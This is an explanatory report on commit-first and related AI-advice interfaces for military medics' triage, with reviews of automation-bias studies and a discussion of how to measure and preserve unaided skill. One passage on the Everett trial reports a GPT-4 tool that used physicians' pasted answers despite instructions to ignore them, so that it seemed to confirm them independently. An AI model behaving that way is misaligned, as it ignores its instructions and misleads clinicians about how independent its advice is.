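A commit-first interface hides the machine's advice until the user has entered a judgment. For a soldier with a small fragment wound in the abdomen, a medic's tablet might work like this:

1. The medic examines the soldier, who is awake, follows commands and has a pulse at his wrist. Meanwhile, the aid calculates a category from a sensor on his chest, but the tablet doesn't display it.
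2. The medic taps "priority".
3. The tablet shows the aid's category, "urgent", next to the medic's. It also shows the main reason, which is that the soldier's heart rate has risen from 90 to 125 in ten minutes.
4. Because the two categories differ, the medic feels the pulse again, counts it this time, and changes the category to urgent. If they had matched, the medic would have moved on.
5. The tablet stores the medic's first and final answers, the aid's category and the time of each.

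### Why the order could matter

A medic who commits to a triage category before seeing the aid's choice can't anchor on it, as the pathologists did on the AI's estimates, so the two answers are separate pieces of evidence.

Take the invented medic who sorts 75% of casualties correctly alone and has an aid that is right for 85%. If their errors are unrelated, 100 casualties divide up as follows:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
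|---|---|---|
| Medic's first answer right | 63.75 | 11.25 |
| Medic's first answer wrong | 21.25 | 3.75 |

When the medic and the aid agree, they are right at least 94% of the time. They disagree about roughly a third of the casualties, and the benefit of the aid depends on how the medic resolves those cases. Accuracy is 75% if the medic always keeps the first answer, the same as without the aid, and 85% if the medic always switches to the aid's answer. To do better than the aid alone, the medic has to choose correctly in more than 65% of the cases where only one of them is right. If a quick recheck led the medic to the right answer in 80% of those cases, accuracy would rise to about 90%.

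The medic's errors and the sensor's won't be entirely unrelated in practice. Both could miss internal bleeding that hasn't yet changed the pulse, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring.

Committing first could also fail if the medic defends the first answer instead of rechecking it. Each entry takes time, and a medic in a hurry can tap any category just to unlock the advice. The stored times might reveal this, for example if someone enters "priority" within a second for every casualty, but only after the medic has spent time on entries that didn't reflect a real judgment.

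Committing to a judgment first may help medics keep their skills, because they make an unaided decision about every casualty and then see a second opinion. This gives them more practice than just reading the AI's label, although they may learn the wrong lesson when the AI is wrong. The main experiments on the order of human and AI judgment did not test this benefit, because they measured accuracy with the AI's help rather than skill afterwards.

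### Experiments that held the advice back

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are intended to make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online participants photos of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient contained the most carbohydrate. In one design, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they clicked for it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

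When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately identified the right ingredient only 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs did so 27% of the time, and people without AI did so 49% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Even with forcing, people followed the wrong advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately.

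Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% with immediate advice. These averages imply that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. The researchers combined the three forcing designs for these comparisons and found no significant differences among the designs, so the results don't show that committing first works better than a delay or a button.

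Professionals showed a similar but smaller effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the X-ray, and eight entered their own findings before seeing the AI's. To measure the effect of wrong advice, the researchers looked at the findings that experts are most likely to agree on.

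| Correct answers | Advice shown at once | Advice held back at first |
|---|---|---|
| Meals, AI wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Meals, all questions | 56% | 57% |
| Dog X-rays, clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Dog X-rays, clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Dog X-rays, all findings | 91% | 90% |

The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, nearly all of them cases where they had disagreed with it. They kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements, even though the AI was 94% accurate across all findings and more accurate than they were.

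Committing first made less difference for urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding, compared with 65% of those who committed first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists checked urgent findings more carefully regardless of the AI's advice. If medics do the same, committing first would mostly affect decisions about casualties who can wait.

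### When is it worth the cost?

Suppose committing first adds *g* percentage points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and removes *l* points when it is right. It then improves overall accuracy only if the aid's own accuracy, *a*, is low enough:

a < g / (g + l)

For the dog X-rays, *g* is 4 and *l* is 2, so committing first would help only if the AI was right less than 67% of the time. For the meals, *g* is 19 and *l* is about 5, so the limit is 79%. If an aid is right for 85% of casualties, committing first would lead to about one fewer correct decision in every 100, using either set of numbers.

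These estimates are rough, because the differences in the X-ray study could easily be due to chance and the five-point loss in the meal study is inferred from rounded averages. But the formula shows that, on accuracy alone, the case for committing first weakens as the aid gets better.

Committing first might still be worthwhile if it preserves skill. In the earlier example, a year of relying on the aid lowered the medic's unaided accuracy from 75% to 69%. Suppose committing first prevented that loss completely but led to one fewer correct decision per 100 while the aid was working. It would then be the better design if the aid was unavailable for more than about 14% of casualties. If it prevented only half the loss, that threshold would be 25%. Choosing between these figures would require testing medics' unaided performance after months of using each design.

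### Where seeing the AI first worked as well or better

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first worked with ordinary resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

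Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the advice, so the AI seems to have helped in either order. However, the group that saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

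One reason may be that the AI was better at these cases than most of the physicians. It scored 87% alone, so moving physicians closer to its answers would usually raise their scores. The researchers didn't plant wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order protects better when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's advice and fell in 8%.

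Another possible reason is that the AI copied the physicians. Those who answered first had to paste their answers into the system, and it sometimes used them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem in eight AI models and describes how a clinician's stated reasoning can improve or worsen a model's later advice.

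A commit-first triage aid should therefore assign its category without access to the medic's. Otherwise it may repeat the medic's mistake and appear to confirm it independently. This is a particular risk with chatbots that use everything the medic has typed as input. Software that calculates a score only from sensor readings would avoid it.

Answering first doesn't always make people more independent, either. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis from the start with physicians who made an initial diagnosis before seeing it. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups, but those who answered first agreed with the AI more, the opposite of what happened with the veterinary radiologists.

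Broader evidence also somewhat supports showing advice early. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. A hand-off doesn't necessarily mean that the clinician commits first, though, since the AI can also work first, with a person checking the result.

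### People who answer first can still be misled

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. After giving an answer, participants saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its verdict, and could change their answer. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

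When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, from 62.3% to 57.5%. It fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points. Wrong advice clearly still misled some people who had already answered, but no group saw the AI's advice before answering, so the study can't show whether answering first reduced the harm.

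The comparison is also uneven because each first answer was about a single image, while the final answer was about the whole examination. Seeing the other images should have made people more accurate, so the harm from wrong advice may have been greater than 4.8 points and the benefit of right advice smaller than 13.4. Only 92 final answers followed wrong advice, so the figures for students and qualified staff are especially imprecise.

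Two other studies found more favorable results from revising a first answer. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents grade mammograms without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw their earlier grades alongside the AI's output. They changed 216 of 2,230 grades (9.7%), raising 125 and lowering 91. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the residents graded 72.0% as suspicious at first and 82.3% after revision. Nobody reread the mammograms without AI, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

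In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases with or without AI help. Those with help had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. Seeing the AI's suggestions rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Less experienced people seem more willing to revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, changed about 5% of the answers where they disagreed with the AI. Student radiographers said the AI's verdict changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers. These percentages measure different things, but they fit the idea that committing first makes experts hard to persuade but leaves beginners easily swayed, even when the advice is wrong.

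Inexperienced medics may behave more like the students. If so, a commit-first screen would need to help them settle disagreements with the AI. It could prompt the medic to repeat a specific check, such as counting the pulse, before choosing between the two categories. Asking "Are you sure?" is unlikely to be enough, because a "Verify" prompt made no difference in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

### Showing advice only on request

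If the AI gives advice only on request, a medic loses no time on casualties whose category is obvious. In the meal experiment, results with this design did not differ significantly from results when people committed to a judgment first.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard medical AI researcher, to show AI assistance only when clinicians are unsure. His team had tested 227 radiologists and found that AI help didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its advice too little weight. They benefited most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident.

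This approach is weak because people don't always know when they need help. A medic who is confidently wrong about a casualty won't press the button, and confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the ECG and pathology experiments. The design in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* addresses this by showing the advice after a first decision only if the two conflict. On a triage tablet, this would warn a confident medic whose decision conflicted with the advice, and skip the advice screen when the two matched.

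### Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong

Some researchers propose selective prediction, in which the software withholds its advice when that advice is likely to mislead the user.

A 2023 simulation suggested that hiding an AI's less certain diagnoses would have reduced the number of times it led clinicians from a right diagnosis to a wrong one by an estimated 42%. The simulation used results from 40 clinicians who had diagnosed 200 knee scans with and without AI. The AI had led them from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 132 times and from a wrong one to a right one 833 times. But the researchers assumed that clinicians would do exactly as well when the AI's diagnosis was hidden as when they had no AI. They also used the same results to choose which diagnoses to hide and to estimate the benefit, which tends to exaggerate it.

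*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption about silence with 259 hospital clinicians. The clinicians decided whether patients struggling to breathe needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. When a prediction was wrong, some clinicians saw it anyway and others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only these wrong predictions and a few correct ones that the system also withheld.

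| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of AI advice about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed that it wasn't one. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among those who had never used AI in their work and two points among those who had, though the two groups also differed in age and training.

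The experiment tested selective prediction under favorable conditions, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which AI advice to hide. A real system would have to estimate when its advice was wrong, and would still show some bad advice.

A blank on a triage tablet could lead to under-triage if a medic took it to mean "not urgent". Combining the two designs might help. If medics always had to enter their own category before seeing whether the aid had any advice, a blank couldn't influence that first answer.

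### Asking for findings instead of a verdict

An aid can also base its suggestions on findings the user enters. Cairns and colleagues tested this with ECGs. Readers recorded the features they saw, and software suggested every diagnosis for which those features met at least half the criteria. Accuracy was 51.4% with this system and 42.6% with ordinary reading, a difference that could be due to chance. The average time per ECG rose from 109 to 630 seconds, partly because the readers were new to the system.

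This approach should suit triage better because triage involves far fewer findings. The German paramedics' smart glasses worked in much the same way. They made triage much more accurate, but it took more than twice as long.

An important advantage for medics is that they have to examine the casualty to get the advice, because a single careless tap won't unlock it. But the aid relies entirely on the medic's findings, so if the medic wrongly reports a wrist pulse, it will apply the rules correctly and still give the wrong category. Adding sensor readings would provide a check, and the tablet could then show which of the medic's findings differs from the sensor reading.

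### What five seconds per casualty costs

If committing first adds five seconds per casualty, triaging 20 casualties takes 100 seconds longer. The medic reaches the last casualty 95 seconds later, and the average casualty about 48 seconds later.

The added time matters less when triage is slower. The German paramedics, working unaided, took 16.6 seconds per casualty, so sorting 20 people would take them about five and a half minutes, and the extra step would add 30%. Responders in the subway simulation took 43 seconds to triage and treat each casualty, so the step would add about 12%.

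Disagreements take extra time too. In the earlier example, the medic and the aid would disagree about seven of the 20 casualties. If each recheck took 15 seconds, the rechecks would add 105 seconds, bringing the total delay to nearly three and a half minutes. Committing first wouldn't cause all of this delay, because a medic who saw the advice immediately should also recheck some casualties. Entering the judgment might add no time if the medic has to record a category anyway.

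Experiments have found that committing first adds little or no time, but their tasks were much longer than triage. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray whether they gave their judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. A five-second delay would be undetectable in tasks this long, so a unit would have to time its own medics. The 30-second forced wait used in the meal experiment would add ten minutes for 20 casualties, which is impractical.

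### When to waive it

Medics shouldn't have to touch a tablet before they stop major bleeding or open an airway. This rules out using the quick initial pass in Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) to have them commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. That step fits better on the slower second pass.

Warnings about casualties the medic has already sorted should also appear immediately. If one casualty's heart rate rises sharply while the medic is treating another, hiding the alarm until the medic enters a new category for the first would defeat its purpose.

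Helpers with no triage training are another exception. Their first answer would provide little useful evidence, and they would make few correct decisions that wrong advice could overturn. An aid that asked them simple questions about the casualty would probably be safer.

The hardest case is a trained medic with too many casualties. A unit could set a limit in advance, such as a number of unsorted casualties per medic, above which the tablet shows its advice immediately. Timed drills would be the best way to choose that number. The tablet could also have a "show advice now" button and record each use. If medics pressed it for every casualty, their unit shouldn't assume they were still practicing unaided.

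Units could keep the commit-first screen on in most exercises that use the aid, where a delay harms nobody and the extra decisions are useful practice. Medics would still need some exercises with the waiver on, so that an attack isn't the first time they see advice without having entered their own answer.

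## How could a medical unit tell whether its medics are keeping their skills?

A unit could regularly test its medics with the AI aid off and compare their scores with those from before they received it. The unit should also give them some wrong advice in exercises to find out how often they catch it. Small units will struggle to get clear answers, because detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 69% takes about 44 medics sorting 20 casualties each. Hospitals and aviation regulators have adopted safeguards against skill loss, but nobody seems to have tested whether those safeguards work.

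### What to measure

The most important measure is unaided triage accuracy, because good results with AI can hide a lack of skill. Lenharo describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. This is an example of never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill, rather than deskilling, but a medic's aided scores could be just as misleading.

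A unit should also measure how accurately its medics sort casualties when the aid is set to give wrong advice, and compare that with their unaided accuracy on the same casualties. For a fair comparison, half the medics could sort a given casualty with wrong advice and the other half with none.

Finally, the unit should record how often medics override the AI's wrong advice and how often they override its right advice. A medic who overrides 60% of wrong advice might be good at spotting errors, or might distrust the AI and override 60% of all its advice.

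### Why agreement with the aid misleads

How often a medic agrees with a tablet is a poor measure of skill, as is how often a physician changes an ECG report. Suppose two medics each sort 100 casualties with an aid that sorts 85 of them correctly, and Medic A always chooses the right category when overriding the aid.

| | Medic A | Medic B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the aid | 85 | 85 |
| Overrode wrong advice | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
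| Overrode right advice | 0 of 85 | 15 of 85 |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 70 |

Both medics have an agreement rate of 85%, but one makes no mistakes and the other makes 30.

Real people fall between these extremes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photos and the specifications. The extra verdicts made people override right advice less often (25% of the time instead of 30%), but also wrong advice (36% instead of 42%). People became more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling good advice from bad.

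A triage aid that showed separate assessments from its camera and its heart-rate sensor might have the same effect. If the unit tracked only how often medics agreed with the aid, it could mistake this effect for better teamwork.

A commit-first interface allows two more precise measures, because it records the medic's answer before the advice appears. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) both use them:

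- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the medic switches to the right answer, out of those where the medic was wrong at first and the aid was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the medic keeps the right answer, out of those where the medic was right at first and the aid was wrong.

In the earlier example, the medic is right 75% of the time and the aid 85%. For about 21 casualties in 100, the medic is wrong and the aid is right, and for about 11 it is the other way round. If the medic switches to the aid's answer in 15 of the 21 cases and keeps the right answer in nine of the 11, the scores are 71% and 82%.

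However, neither score measures triage skill. If the medic's unaided accuracy fell to 60%, only nine casualties would be in the second group, but the medic could still keep the right answer for about 82% of them. The unit would miss the decline unless it also looked at the medic's first answers.

A unit also has little basis for deciding what score a medic should reach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of them used laypeople or crowd workers, and the review found little consensus on which measures to use.

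### How many decisions does a test need?

A single medic's score varies a lot by chance. A medic who is right 75% of the time will score between 11 and 18 out of 20 on about 96% of tests. A drop from 15 to 12 is therefore no reason to conclude that the medic has lost skill.

For a group, the number of decisions needed in each testing period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

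Here p₁ and p₂ are the group's accuracy in the two periods. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 75% to 69%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.2139) / 0.0036 ≈ 875

At 20 casualties per medic, that is 44 medics in each period. A unit with 12 medics would have only 240 decisions, enough to detect a fall of about 12 percentage points. To detect a smaller fall, it would have to pool its results with other units or test its medics several times.

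The formula holds only if every decision is independent, but a medic who misjudges one casualty with a faint pulse may misjudge the next one too. If a different group of medics takes the test each time, the unit has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of casualties per medic and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same medic.

| Correlation (ρ) | Multiplier | Medics needed per period |
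|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 61 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 86 |
| 0.10 | 2.90 | 127 |

Testing the same medics both times avoids much of this increase, because their stable differences in ability cancel out. The unit would still need extra medics if some lost much more skill than others.

The used-car experiment provides a rough check on this calculation. With 960 decisions per group, from 60 people making 16 each, Mishra and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of 5.9 percentage points. Accuracy varied greatly between cars but hardly at all between participants. Medics will probably differ more in skill, but case difficulty could still distort the results, since an easier second set of casualties can hide a real decline. The simplest solution is to prepare two sets, give each to half the medics in the first test, and swap them in the second.

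Units should be especially concerned about urgent casualties, but these are harder to study because there are fewer of them. If a third of casualties are urgent, detecting the same six-point fall in urgent cases alone would take about three times as many medics.

### A trial of drills with and without AI

A fall in scores wouldn't show that the AI aid caused the decline, since medics forget skills anyway. To find out, the military could randomly assign whole units to drill with or without AI. Assigning individual medics would work less well because medics in the same unit train together.

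All the medics would take an unaided test first and learn to operate the aid. For the next year, one group of units would use it in every mass-casualty drill, and the other would do equally long drills without it. At six and 12 months, every medic would take another unaided test, with new casualties and examiners who didn't know the medic's group. In a final exercise with the aid on, it would give some wrong advice.

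If unaided accuracy fell only in the group that drilled with AI, the loss of manual practice would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both groups, ordinary skill decay would be the better explanation. The final exercise matters because medics who drilled by hand might keep their skills but use the aid badly.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose each unit has ten medics who sort 20 casualties each. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.05 between decisions by the same medic and 0.01 between decisions by different medics in the same unit. The multiplier is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 + 180 × 0.01, or 3.75, and each group needs about 17 units. That makes about 340 medics across the two groups, although adjusting for their scores on the first test would reduce the number.

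If the military can't supply enough tablets for everyone at once, it could choose at random which units get them first. It could then compare those units with the ones still waiting, at little extra cost.

### What hospitals do now

In October 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. At Banner Health, a US hospital system, every AI tool goes through a review before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Before launching an AI tool, health systems now also design a way to switch it off (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*).

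An off switch can stop a faulty tool from doing more harm, but it doesn't ensure that staff can work without the tool. To ensure that, a hospital would have to switch the tool off occasionally and measure how well staff perform. Apparently no published trial has shown that any of these safeguards preserves skill.

### What aviation regulators advise

Aviation has more detailed guidance. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival, and to have them practice with various combinations of automatic systems switched off. It also warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones. Unannounced triage tests would apply the same idea to medics.

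The FAA advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month "unless based on validated scientific evidence". The suggested three-month refresher interval for triage doesn't meet that standard yet.

In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European regulator EASA is more cautious about manual flying with passengers on board. It asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it and to monitor flight data for any loss of precision. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible at lower altitudes. Medics can avoid this risk by practicing in drills, where mistakes harm nobody.

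Neither regulator's advice is mandatory. The FAA based its guidance on studies of accidents and incidents, which can reveal a problem but can't show that more manual flying solves it. RASG-PA (2024), a regional aviation safety group, cites a survey of 5,650 respondents by the airline association IATA. The overall result was that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but the survey collected opinions and didn't test anyone's flying.

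Monitoring can also discourage medics from practicing. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists causes of declining skills, including pilots' fear that flight-data systems will flag their errors. If a poor score in an unaided triage drill could hurt a medic's career, medics and their commanders would have a reason to avoid such drills. A unit could reduce this risk by using individual scores only to decide who needs more practice.

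### What military policy requires

British policy comes close to requiring practice without AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which covers AI across the armed forces, calls it essential that training include unusual situations that "trigger reversionary ways of working", meaning a return to older methods. But the instruction doesn't specify how often medics should practice triage without AI or what standard they should meet.

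In the United States, *Readying Military Medicine for AI-Enabled Warfare* (Cole, Simmons and colleagues, 2025) argues that military medical education and doctrine haven't kept up with AI. It recommends adding AI scenarios to simulation exercises and training medical staff to work with AI, but it is a commentary and doesn't test whether this would help. Detailed rules for medics may be premature, since medics don't seem to carry AI triage aids yet.

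### Should some skills lapse?

Preserving every old skill would waste training time. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that 15 or 20 years later they don't need to, because technology can now handle many of those complications without open surgery.

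This argument works best when the new technology can handle its own failures. A hospital may also have another surgeon who can still operate the old way, but a lone medic with a broken tablet has neither backup.

Skill loss can also go unnoticed until the technology is gone. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

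Better hardware would weaken the case for keeping manual triage skills. Slides from the University of Pittsburgh's *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* describe an AI aid that runs on local equipment. Such an aid should keep working when the enemy jams the radio, but it could still run out of power or be damaged in an attack.

Medics would need triage skills even if the aid never broke down, because they have to notice when it is wrong. The invented medic's accuracy falls from 75% to 69% without the aid, and from 40% to 30% when the aid's advice is wrong. If the aid works for 900 of 1,000 casualties and gives wrong advice on 15% of those (135), the lost skill causes six extra errors among the 100 casualties without the aid and 13 or 14 among the 135 with wrong advice.

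With an aid that is right 98% of the time, the second number would drop to about two, so the argument for letting the skill lapse gets stronger as the aid improves. But if medics stopped practicing by hand altogether, their unaided accuracy might fall well below 69%. At 45%, they would make 30 extra errors among the 100 casualties triaged without the aid.

Medics could safely let some skills lapse. For example, if a device calculates a complicated risk score, they don't need to practice calculating it by hand, because the quick checks in SALT don't use it. They do still need to be able to find a pulse, recognize dangerous bleeding and decide who can wait. Participants in *Large-Scale Combat Operation Education and Training Needs*, an interview study about preparing military physicians for a large war, also stressed basics such as tourniquets and airways, and one called tactical medical skills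 "very perishable".

### Who pays in training hours?

Most of the time spent on a live test is that of the soldiers who play the casualties. Suppose 44 medics are tested one at a time, and each takes half an hour to sort 20 soldiers, including the time to reset the scene. One round would take 22 hours of the medics' time in total, 22 hours of an instructor's, and 440 hours of the soldiers'. Testing every three months would take 1,936 person-hours a year.

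Written cases take far less time, since all 44 medics could sort them in a classroom in an hour, but the scores can overestimate how well medics sort people in person. A reasonable compromise would be to give everyone a written test every three months and a random sample a live test.

A medic's first score for triage without AI could come from the Army's initial medic course. *How Military Medicine Is Preparing for the Next Conflict* (Health.mil, 2022) reports that the course's final field exercise has added new material before, including an introduction to caring for casualties whose evacuation is delayed. Such additions would leave less time for a scored triage test.

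Reserve units would find regular testing harder because they have fewer training days. With good records, they could at least spend the available hours on the medics and skills that need them most. Sandboxx's *Army is using AI to help better train special operations medics* describes a course that analyzes students' performance to decide where to spend classroom time, although the course's leaders have to do tedious data entry.

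Whoever buys a triage aid should budget for these hours as part of the purchase. Otherwise, the buyer gets credit for the time the aid saves, while each unit's commander must cut other training to keep medics able to work without it.
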